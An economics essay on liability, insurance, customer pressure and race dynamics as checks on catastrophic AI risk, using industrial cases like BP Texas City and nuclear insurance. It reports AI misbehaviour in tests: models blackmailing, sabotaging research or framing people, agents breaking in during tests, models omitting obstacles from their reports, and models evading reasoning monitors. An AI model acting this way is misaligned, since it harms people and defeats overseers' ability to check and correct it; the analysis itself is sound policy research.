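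Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. American courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up after its subsidiary. In 1998 the Supreme Court settled on a narrow rule, which gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others. Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from plants in the two groups before and after the decision. Plants whose parents gained protection increased their emissions by 5% to 9%. They invested less in equipment to reduce pollution and did not increase production.

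These studies are better evidence about AI than most of the research on reputation, because the people at risk were largely outsiders and the firms changed their behaviour when the law changed what they stood to lose. They also give some support to the case for market concentration. The largest Texan producers could already pay to plug their wells, so the bond made no difference to them. If there were fewer and richer AI developers, fewer of them could escape their debts through bankruptcy.

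However, a developer that can pay for one accident may be unable to pay for a much larger one. In 2025 Trout asked which developers a $20 billion award would bankrupt. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it, while most start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases because their investors might either rescue them or pull out. Since then, Anthropic's value has risen from about $60 billion to $1.75 trillion, and OpenAI's from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion, so $20 billion is now less than 2% of either company's value. But a $10 trillion loss would far exceed the value of either, leaving both in the same position as the smallest Texan producers.

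A parent company's wealth also doesn't deter risk-taking if the law shields it from claims, as Akey and Appel's result shows. A large developer might put its riskiest training in a subsidiary with few assets, or buy the work from a small contractor. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that companies in other industries had done this. The number of small corporations in hazardous industries grew substantially as American courts enforced liability for long-term hazards. Merging developers would strengthen liability only if victims could claim against the whole merged company.

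In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout treated inability to pay as the chief distortion in the industry, but later came to doubt that it was the main problem. In the 2025 article, Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition about two people, but it fits the care model, in which another $20 billion makes little difference to a firm that already stands to lose $1 trillion.

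### How insurance could help

A firm that has passed the cost of its accidents to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by monitoring its customers closely and charging careless ones more. Those higher premiums can also give a reason to prevent accidents to firms that lacked one because bankruptcy would limit what they paid in damages.

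Suppose a start-up with $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Uninsured, it expects to lose $10 million a year, because it can lose no more than its assets. Full insurance at a fair price would cost $200 million a year, so it won't buy any unless the law requires it to. Halving the risk would save the start-up $5 million a year if it were uninsured, but $100 million a year if it were fully insured and the premium reflected the lower risk.

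| The start-up's position | Annual saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|
| Uninsured | $5 million |
| Insured, and the premium falls with the risk | $100 million |
| Insured, and the premium stays the same | Nothing |

Compulsory insurance can therefore multiply the start-up's incentive to be safe by twenty or eliminate it, depending on how well the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

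### Four meanings of "uninsurable"

People often call catastrophic AI risk uninsurable. The word can refer to four different problems, some of which apply only to the worst disasters.

A catastrophic loss may be too large to insure. The biggest liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out a few billion dollars, according to Trout, and no company seems to have put together more than about $20 billion of cover. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. A $10 trillion AI disaster would be about nine times that amount.

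Losses may also hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of claiming in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about eighty times as much in reserve.

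Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, regard this dependence on a few shared models as the only truly new difficulty that AI poses for insurers. Whether it would matter to insurers in a $20 billion disaster depends on who was hurt and how. If a single developer owed the full amount for one cyberattack, its liability insurer would face one very large claim. A faulty update that cost 20,000 businesses $1 million each would cause the same total loss, but their insurers would all have to pay at once.

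Insurers also lack a record from which to set prices. No AI accident has caused $20 billion of damage, so they can't use past cases to estimate how often one will happen. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because Trout found in a review of earlier catastrophes that insurers often coped with risks they had thought about but couldn't measure well. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Life insurers, who had modelled pandemics, got through Covid-19 fairly well, while insurers in other lines, who had not realised that a pandemic would lead to claims on their policies, suffered heavy losses.

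Insurers can charge more to allow for what they don't know about a risk. Trout reports that, in conversations, insurers suggested they might cover catastrophic AI risks for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. But these quotes are for coverage of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects that hardly anyone would sell a policy much above $500 million.

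Finally, a catastrophe may make compensation impossible. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to collect on an insurance policy, and even a disaster that left many survivors could destroy the banks and courts they would need to make a claim.

| What "uninsurable" can mean | $20 billion disaster | $10 trillion disaster | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is too large | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
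| Many policyholders claim at once | Depends on the accident | Almost certainly | Yes |
| There is no record for setting prices | Yes, so cover is expensive | Yes | Yes |
| No one is left to pay or be paid | No | Probably not | Yes |

A $20 billion disaster is therefore hard, but not impossible, to insure. The objection that insurance can't work for AI catastrophes is strongest for disasters hundreds of times larger, because no private arrangement could pay most of the victims.

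### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers offer far less than they could. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to add an exclusion to their general liability policies for harm arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts such forms, published the wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader, "absolute" exclusion that also applies to policies covering company directors and professional mistakes.

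Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements up to May 2026. Insurers had taken a visible position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of these and excluded it in 19.7%. In the remaining 27.5%, an older policy neither mentioned the threat nor ruled it out, so the parties might have to go to court over whether it was covered. No product covered the combined losses of many policyholders if a model they shared failed.

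These figures probably make cover look more generous than it is, because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product was marketed as covering it. Cover also does not match the damage that AI is known to do. A companion paper matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model slowly becomes less accurate as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common kind of recent incident.

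A few specialists have begun to sell insurance written for AI. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's of London market, raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million to companies that pass its audit. A $50 million payout would cover 0.25% of a $20 billion loss. Ordinary policies would not cover the rest, since Trout found it almost certain that they excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

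### How the United States insures nuclear reactors

Reactors once posed the same problem. Utilities would not build them in the 1950s without protection from huge claims, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides compensation in two layers:

- **Private insurance.** The owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of cover, an amount that went up from $450 million in January 2024.
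- **A shared pool.** If the damage exceeds that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. Owners pay in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the pool can raise nearly $16 billion, for a total of roughly $16.3 billion. The owners are not liable for damage above that total. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further damage, but it has not promised to pay.

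In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, the worst nuclear accident on record in a rich country, at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. The capped American scheme would cover less than a tenth of that. As Kierans and colleagues observe, a cap on liability mainly moves the worst of the cost to victims and taxpayers, without reducing the danger itself.

The pool does little to punish the owner at fault either. A careless owner contributes the same $166 million per reactor as everyone else, or about 1% of the pool if it owns one reactor, although it also loses an expensive power station. But the pool gives every owner a stake in how carefully the others behave, which helps explain why they inspect one another.

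If five frontier developers set up a pool that was also $16 billion, each would have to promise about $3.2 billion. The richest could easily afford it, but the pool would make the industry bear only 0.16% of the loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues say the law also holds nuclear operators responsible for attacks by outsiders if the operators neglected security. They would apply the same principle to AI developers whose models criminals misuse.

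Governments can also act as the insurer of last resort. Tran notes that they often do so for nuclear accidents, but questions why taxpayers should insure a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. Cheap public cover would also worsen moral hazard. Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme to appear last among several possible arrangements, partly because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

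### Would compulsory insurance make developers safer?

Trout proposes a law that would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. The policy would have to cover at least about $2 billion and could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

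Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies this large, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the one nuclear operators have. If the developers couldn't agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Either way there would be a single insurer, which Trout sees as an advantage because it would keep the whole benefit of any safety research it paid for. Competing insurers do less of this research because it also helps their rivals' customers.

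At a premium of 10% of the maximum payout, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. That price is too low to change a developer's plans on its own. The scheme would be valuable because an insurer with its own money at risk and access to the developers' engineers could refuse cover to anyone who ignored its safety rules. Trout's employer stands to gain if regulation by insurance becomes common, but it could just as easily lose business to a mutual run by the developers.

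Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical because of the record of cybersecurity insurance. Insurers have found it hard to judge how secure a company is, so they set prices largely by things they can easily check, such as its size and industry. AI systems are newer, change faster and are harder for outsiders to understand. A developer that improved its safety might therefore not get lower premiums. Insurers might also exclude so many risks that the policy would cover little.

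An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff, in earlier work with Daniel Woods, described how lawyers who manage the response to data breaches discourage investigators from writing down what they find, because it could help people suing the company. This protects the company and its insurer but makes it harder for anyone to learn from the breach. Such secrecy would be particularly damaging in AI, where little is known about how models fail.

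Trout replies that insurers don't need precise prices. They can require specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use more than a password to log in. Even a crude premium that grew with the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. A government regulator would also face the same shortage of expertise.

These replies are reasonable, but Trout also identifies a serious weakness in the case for a single insurer. Under negligence, a developer owes nothing if it meets the industry's standard, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping the standard low. It might avoid researching better precautions, because every customer that failed to adopt them would then be liable. Strict liability removes this incentive, since the insurer has to pay regardless of the standard. If insurance were mandatory without strict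 liability, one company could have great influence over safety standards and a reason not to raise them.

### Charging for catastrophes that almost happened

If nobody can pay after a catastrophe, the government could charge developers for the risk beforehand. Trout has suggested that the government sell insurance for disasters that private insurers can't handle, and that developers be required to buy it. For extinction, this would effectively be a tax, and the government could spend the revenue on safety.

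In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court should award punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. The award would be highest where the precautions needed to prevent the limited harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

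Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, most of which the developer would never pay. If the court charges $10 billion after a near miss, the developer's expected payment is also $1 billion. A leading developer could afford $10 billion, so the judgment-proof problem largely disappears.

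The main objection is that the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In this example, the right award would be $1 billion if the chance was 1 in 100,000 and $100 billion if it was 1 in 1,000. Experts on AI risk disagree by more than that factor of 100. A judge or jury would have to choose between them, and developers might find the result close to arbitrary.

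American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, less than 5% of what the calculation requires.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening and being noticed. If a dangerous model had only a 0.1% chance of causing a near miss, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer might still be unable to pay. Heavy penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would probably need strict reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers. But it would address the greatest weakness of ordinary liability, which makes developers pay only after a disaster.

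### The law in late 2026

California's case against OpenAI comes closest to testing whether courts will act on a near miss. The state sued on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and over alleged wider safety failures. The state argued in its complaint that the attack was ["entirely foreseeable"](#) given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

California claims that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its work is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The nuisance claim matters most here because it concerns danger to people who never dealt with OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any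 profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, a defence similar to the tugboat owner's.

California is seeking a modest fixed penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of consumer protection law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the roughly 700 AI agents in the attack as one violation, the total would be $3.5 million, or 0.035% of OpenAI's revenue in a recent quarter. Counting every Californian whom OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger sum. Weil proposes charging developers for the chance of a much worse accident, but none of the reported claims would do that. A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing would probably affect the company more than the fines.

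The complaint also gives an example of hidden near misses. It alleges that OpenAI privately acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state also asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. His fortune would add almost nothing to the compensation available after a catastrophe, but personal liability could still affect his decisions. An executive may care more about losing his own money than about a much larger loss to shareholders.

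Congress has not settled who pays when an AI model harms a third party, and the two proposals described here are not law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had not been using the developer's product. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI to sue its developer, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (October 2026).

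The European Union, by contrast, has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents, and a debate over who is responsible when a model does harm during testing, before its developer has sold it.

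## Does the safety that customers pay for also prevent catastrophes?

Courts and insurers would not compensate victims for most of the harm from a very large catastrophe. But pressure from customers would protect outsiders if the work that makes a model reliable for buyers also makes it safe for everyone else, as a driver's good brakes protect pedestrians. Evidence about how competition affects customers' safety would then apply to catastrophes.

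### Who values which safety work?

Safety work on AI falls into three kinds, according to who benefits from it.

| Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer-only | Stopping a bookkeeping agent from misreading invoices; stopping a legal assistant from citing cases that don't exist |
| Shared | Stopping an agent from breaking rules to finish a task; getting it to admit when it has failed; stopping hidden instructions on a web page from taking control of it |
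| Outsider-only | Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon; containing an unreleased model during tests; protecting a model from thieves who would remove its safeguards |

Bengio and colleagues similarly list unreliability and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction, and put deliberate misuse in another category. But separate dangers can have a common remedy, so their list doesn't show how much the work of preventing them overlaps.

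Even when the same safety work protects both customers and outsiders, customers may want much less of it than outsiders need. Suppose an agent does something reckless in one task out of 10 million. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year would see this about once every 1,000 years, so it has almost no reason to pay for an improvement. If all the developer's customers together give the agent 10 billion tasks a year, it will act recklessly about 1,000 times a year, and any of those acts might hurt an outsider.

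### The refinery with a good injury record

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. It damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and an order required 43,000 people to stay indoors, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

BP then set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other events that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people, including neighbours. BP had greatly reduced its injury rate and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.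 The panel called this a mistake that had created "a false sense of confidence", and found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the cause of the explosion, which was outside the panel's job, and its account shows how the mistake affected decisions. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business, although releases of hazardous material had risen by 52% in two years, from 399 to 607 a year. BP's executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

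Managers also had personal reasons to concentrate on injuries. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion reported that managers were judged on injuries during their own time in the job, while neglected equipment might not fail until someone else was in charge. Until 2003, bonuses had depended partly on finishing process-safety tasks on time. After BP dropped that measure, the share finished on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Lack of money doesn't explain the neglect, since the refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, yet head office asked it to cut its budget by 25% for the following year.

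The government's safety inspectors also paid less attention to rare disasters, because they concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

One disaster can't show how common this problem is. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched injury rates with records of major accidents from 1996 to 2000 at 1,086 American facilities that stored dangerous chemicals. Facilities that had suffered a death, an evacuation or other serious damage had injury rates 24% lower than the rest. This was mainly because the most hazardous plants, such as petrochemical works, injure relatively few workers, while poultry processors injure many but store smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals. After adjusting for how hazardous each site was, the researchers found no statistically significant link between injury rates and major accidents.

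Only 53 of the facilities had such an accident, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. It also found weak evidence that facilities with extremely high injury rates had more chemical accidents that hurt people. A very poor everyday safety record may therefore be a warning sign, even if a good one is little reassurance. The study isn't entirely independent of the Baker panel, because Isadore Rosenthal worked on both.

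Elliott and colleagues point out that preventing injuries quickly lowers a firm's workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may take years to appear. Similarly, fixing a fault that annoys customers should soon affect an AI developer's sales, but the developer might never know that it had prevented a catastrophe.

However, the overlap between preventing routine harms and preventing catastrophes could be much larger in AI than in oil refining. A refinery handrail prevents falls but does nothing for a corroded pipe. An AI agent that deletes a client's files to finish a job might have the same underlying fault as one that attacks a power grid to finish a job, and the same training might correct both.

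### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. If its effects carry over widely, training a model to behave well in an office should also make it less dangerous elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas. A model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers then compared several kinds of training:

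- About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%.
- Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice did about as well as that larger set, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

The model trained on giving advice also did best in a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the overlap between the safety customers pay for and the safety that prevents catastrophes can be large. Users ask for advice about difficult decisions, so customers might pay for better advice, and here training on advice changed what the model did when it had the power to cause harm.

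But the same research also contains an example of safety training that suited customers' main use at the time and failed to carry over to a more dangerous one. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat. That had been good enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but it didn't prepare them to act on their own with access to tools.

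Anthropic later trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. BP had the same problem with its injury rate. A customer who saw only the test score could not tell which kind of training had produced it.

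In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that the right training can carry over, but not that most training does. Anthropic's explanation of its models' break-ins during tests also suggests that faults can persist. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to poor security and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models.

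OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than their predecessor and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Both faults matter to customers. If good conduct depended on a single underlying trait, we would expect both to have changed in the same direction.

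A developer can also satisfy customers without changing the model. OpenAI made the omissions much rarer by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This helps Codex users, but the model presumably behaves as before when used without those instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the more powerful of the two models, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Customers would have been unlikely to notice this change, since a model can be pleasant to work with every day and still be harder to check for rare, dangerous behaviour.

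Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Customers can punish a developer only for the models they have used, so their satisfaction offers little protection if the danger comes from later models.

### Safeguards that get in customers' way

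Some safety work that protects only outsiders makes the product worse for ordinary users. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). A customer whose innocent request looks suspicious may therefore get a worse answer than she is paying for.

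An invented example shows why a developer might be tempted to relax such a filter. Suppose 10 requests in every million come from attackers.

| Filter | Harmless requests rerouted | Attackers' requests stopped | Attackers' requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Relaxed | 1,000 | 6 | 4 |

If the developer relaxes the filter, customers will appreciate getting 4,000 fewer inferior answers, but they are unlikely to notice that the filter also lets through four times as many requests from attackers. Competition for these customers therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to relax it.

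Rerouting can also affect how a model looks in comparisons. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If safeguards caused the switch, they left Anthropic without a complete result on a test that buyers may look at. But this probably affected sales less than price did, since OpenAI said its model scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost.

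Customers' indifference evidently does not stop developers from adopting safeguards against catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of more capable models. The companies may have acted out of conscience or fear of regulation. But most of these measures were voluntary, so a company under enough pressure could often have reversed them.

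Protecting outsiders need not make the product worse. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes having Claude train models to correct 10 kinds of misbehaviour, including privacy violations. For all 10, Claude found fixes that improved the models' behaviour scores without reducing their abilities. The training was trying to improve those same test scores, so they are only weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. If such fixes do carry over, customers would have little reason to resist them, but the developer would still have to spend time and computing power that could have gone into things customers notice.

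### What buyers seem to want

A developer's advertising roughly shows what it thinks will persuade customers. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.2 puts safety and alignment second to last, after professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, and before pricing. The order of headings is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the months after its models' break-in.

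Business buyers want some kinds of safety. A bank that lets an agent into its files needs to know that the agent won't leak them or follow instructions in a stranger's email. A developer could therefore truthfully say that safety sells while talking entirely about customer-only and shared work. A survey that asked buyers how much they valued "safety" would be ambiguous in the same way. A more informative survey would ask how much extra they would pay for a model that worked no better for them but was harder for terrorists to misuse. Most companies would probably offer very little, though a government might offer more because it would have to deal with the attack.

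Buyers may even pay for changes that make models harder to supervise. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports growing concern that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. OpenAI also advertises that GPT-6.2 gets better results with fewer output tokens, the units of text that business customers pay for. A customer who pays by the token has a reason to prefer shorter reasoning and little reason to care whether a monitor can still follow it, though shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily conceal more.

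### How much overlap is enough?

The answer depends on whether we are asking if competition reduces the risk of catastrophe at all, or if it reduces the risk enough.

For competition to reduce the risk at all, a small overlap may do. Suppose $1 billion spent on the safety that customers want prevents as much catastrophic risk as $200 million spent directly on preventing catastrophes, an overlap of 20%. Now suppose competition leads a developer to spend an extra $1 billion on what customers want, and to pay for some of it by cutting outsider-only work. With the earlier care model's assumption about how quickly money reduces risk, the results are:

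| Cut in outsider-only work | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | Falls by 18% |
| $100 million | Falls by 10% |
| $200 million | No change |
| $500 million | Rises by 35% |
| $1 billion | More than doubles |

Competition reduces the risk only if the overlap is larger than the fraction of the new spending that is taken from outsider-only work. If all the new spending is added to the existing safety budget, even a 5% overlap helps a little. But even a 90% overlap isn't enough if the developer just moves researchers from outsider-only work to the safety work customers pay for. The same condition applies to Tsoy's result that competing firms buy more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

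Nobody has measured how much AI developers cut back on safety work that benefits only outsiders in order to satisfy customers, but they have plenty of opportunity to do so because the same researchers, computers and weeks before a launch can serve either purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has faced a related choice. Lindsey says it has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The stated reasons concern safety rather than sales, and include the need to investigate recent misbehaviour. But commercial pressure could also affect how a team chooses between two kinds of safety research.

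The Texas City refinery explosion suggests a partial remedy, which is to measure the neglected kind of safety work separately and reward people for it. The Baker panel recommended separate indicators for process safety, and the industry has since developed and tracked safety indicators, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. An AI developer could similarly tie managers' bonuses to safety work that protects only outsiders. The developer would need several measures and some tests that its researchers never used for training, or it might repeat the mistake Anthropic made with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

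Customer pressure can make AI safe enough only if the safety work that customers pay for eliminates almost all of the catastrophic risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and this work could eventually eliminate nine-tenths of it. The rest comes from misuse, theft and other dangers that customers won't pay to prevent. Competition for customers then can't push the risk below 1%, a hundred times the level that society would choose in the care model. To reach society's level, the work would have to eliminate 99.9% of the risk.

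## Does a developer take more care if the catastrophe would ruin it too?

The people who run AI companies may still fear dangers that customers won't pay to prevent. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of the factory's pollution, they couldn't avoid a global catastrophe by living somewhere else. If an AI system escaped human control, its developer could lose its business, and the developer's owners and staff could lose their lives.

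People have held back from using or building dangerous weapons before because they feared being harmed too. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that biological weapons have rarely been used because they are likely to infect the user. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that scientists in the Second World War worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and the work went on after calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely. An early hydrogen bomb, for example, exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated.

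Each person at the company has a strong motive to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too, but that motive is small relative to the total harm. If humans went extinct, the staff of a 5,000-person company would account for fewer than one in a million of the deaths.

Rivalry further weakens a developer's motive to take care. Suppose three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them and cost the world $100 trillion in total. Releasing a model early would raise one developer's value by $15 billion, of which $12 billion would come from its rivals, but would add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

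| Whose gains and losses count | Gain from early release | Expected loss from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| All three developers' | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Everyone's | $3 billion | $1 trillion |

The developer releases the model early. The hazard externality is the $20 billion of the industry's $30 billion expected loss that falls on its rivals. If the three developers merged, the new company would count the whole $30 billion and wait. But it would still ignore the $970 billion expected loss outside the industry, so it would release the model early if doing so earned it $40 billion.

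### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the model that later work builds on. Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

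A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and building a safe AI first is worth 1. If a rival succeeds instead, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike one another. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

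s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Dislike between teams | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate (e = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Complete (e = 1) | 50% | 80% |

The prospect of shared ruin makes every team perfectly careful if none of them minds who wins. The danger comes from wanting to beat the others, and it usually grows with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

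*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a similar race. In the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two players compete for at least five rounds, after which the race has a 20% chance of ending each round. A safe move takes a player forward one step, at a cost. An unsafe move takes them forward one and a half steps but raises the chance that the winner will lose everything. Participants often made unsafe moves even when that chance could reach 90%, and they did so more often when they were behind.

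This suggests that the prospect of ruin does little to restrain people who are losing. But unlike a shared catastrophe, which would also harm the loser, the game threatened only the winner, so a player who was behind had little to fear from the risks either player took.

### Two rivals or many

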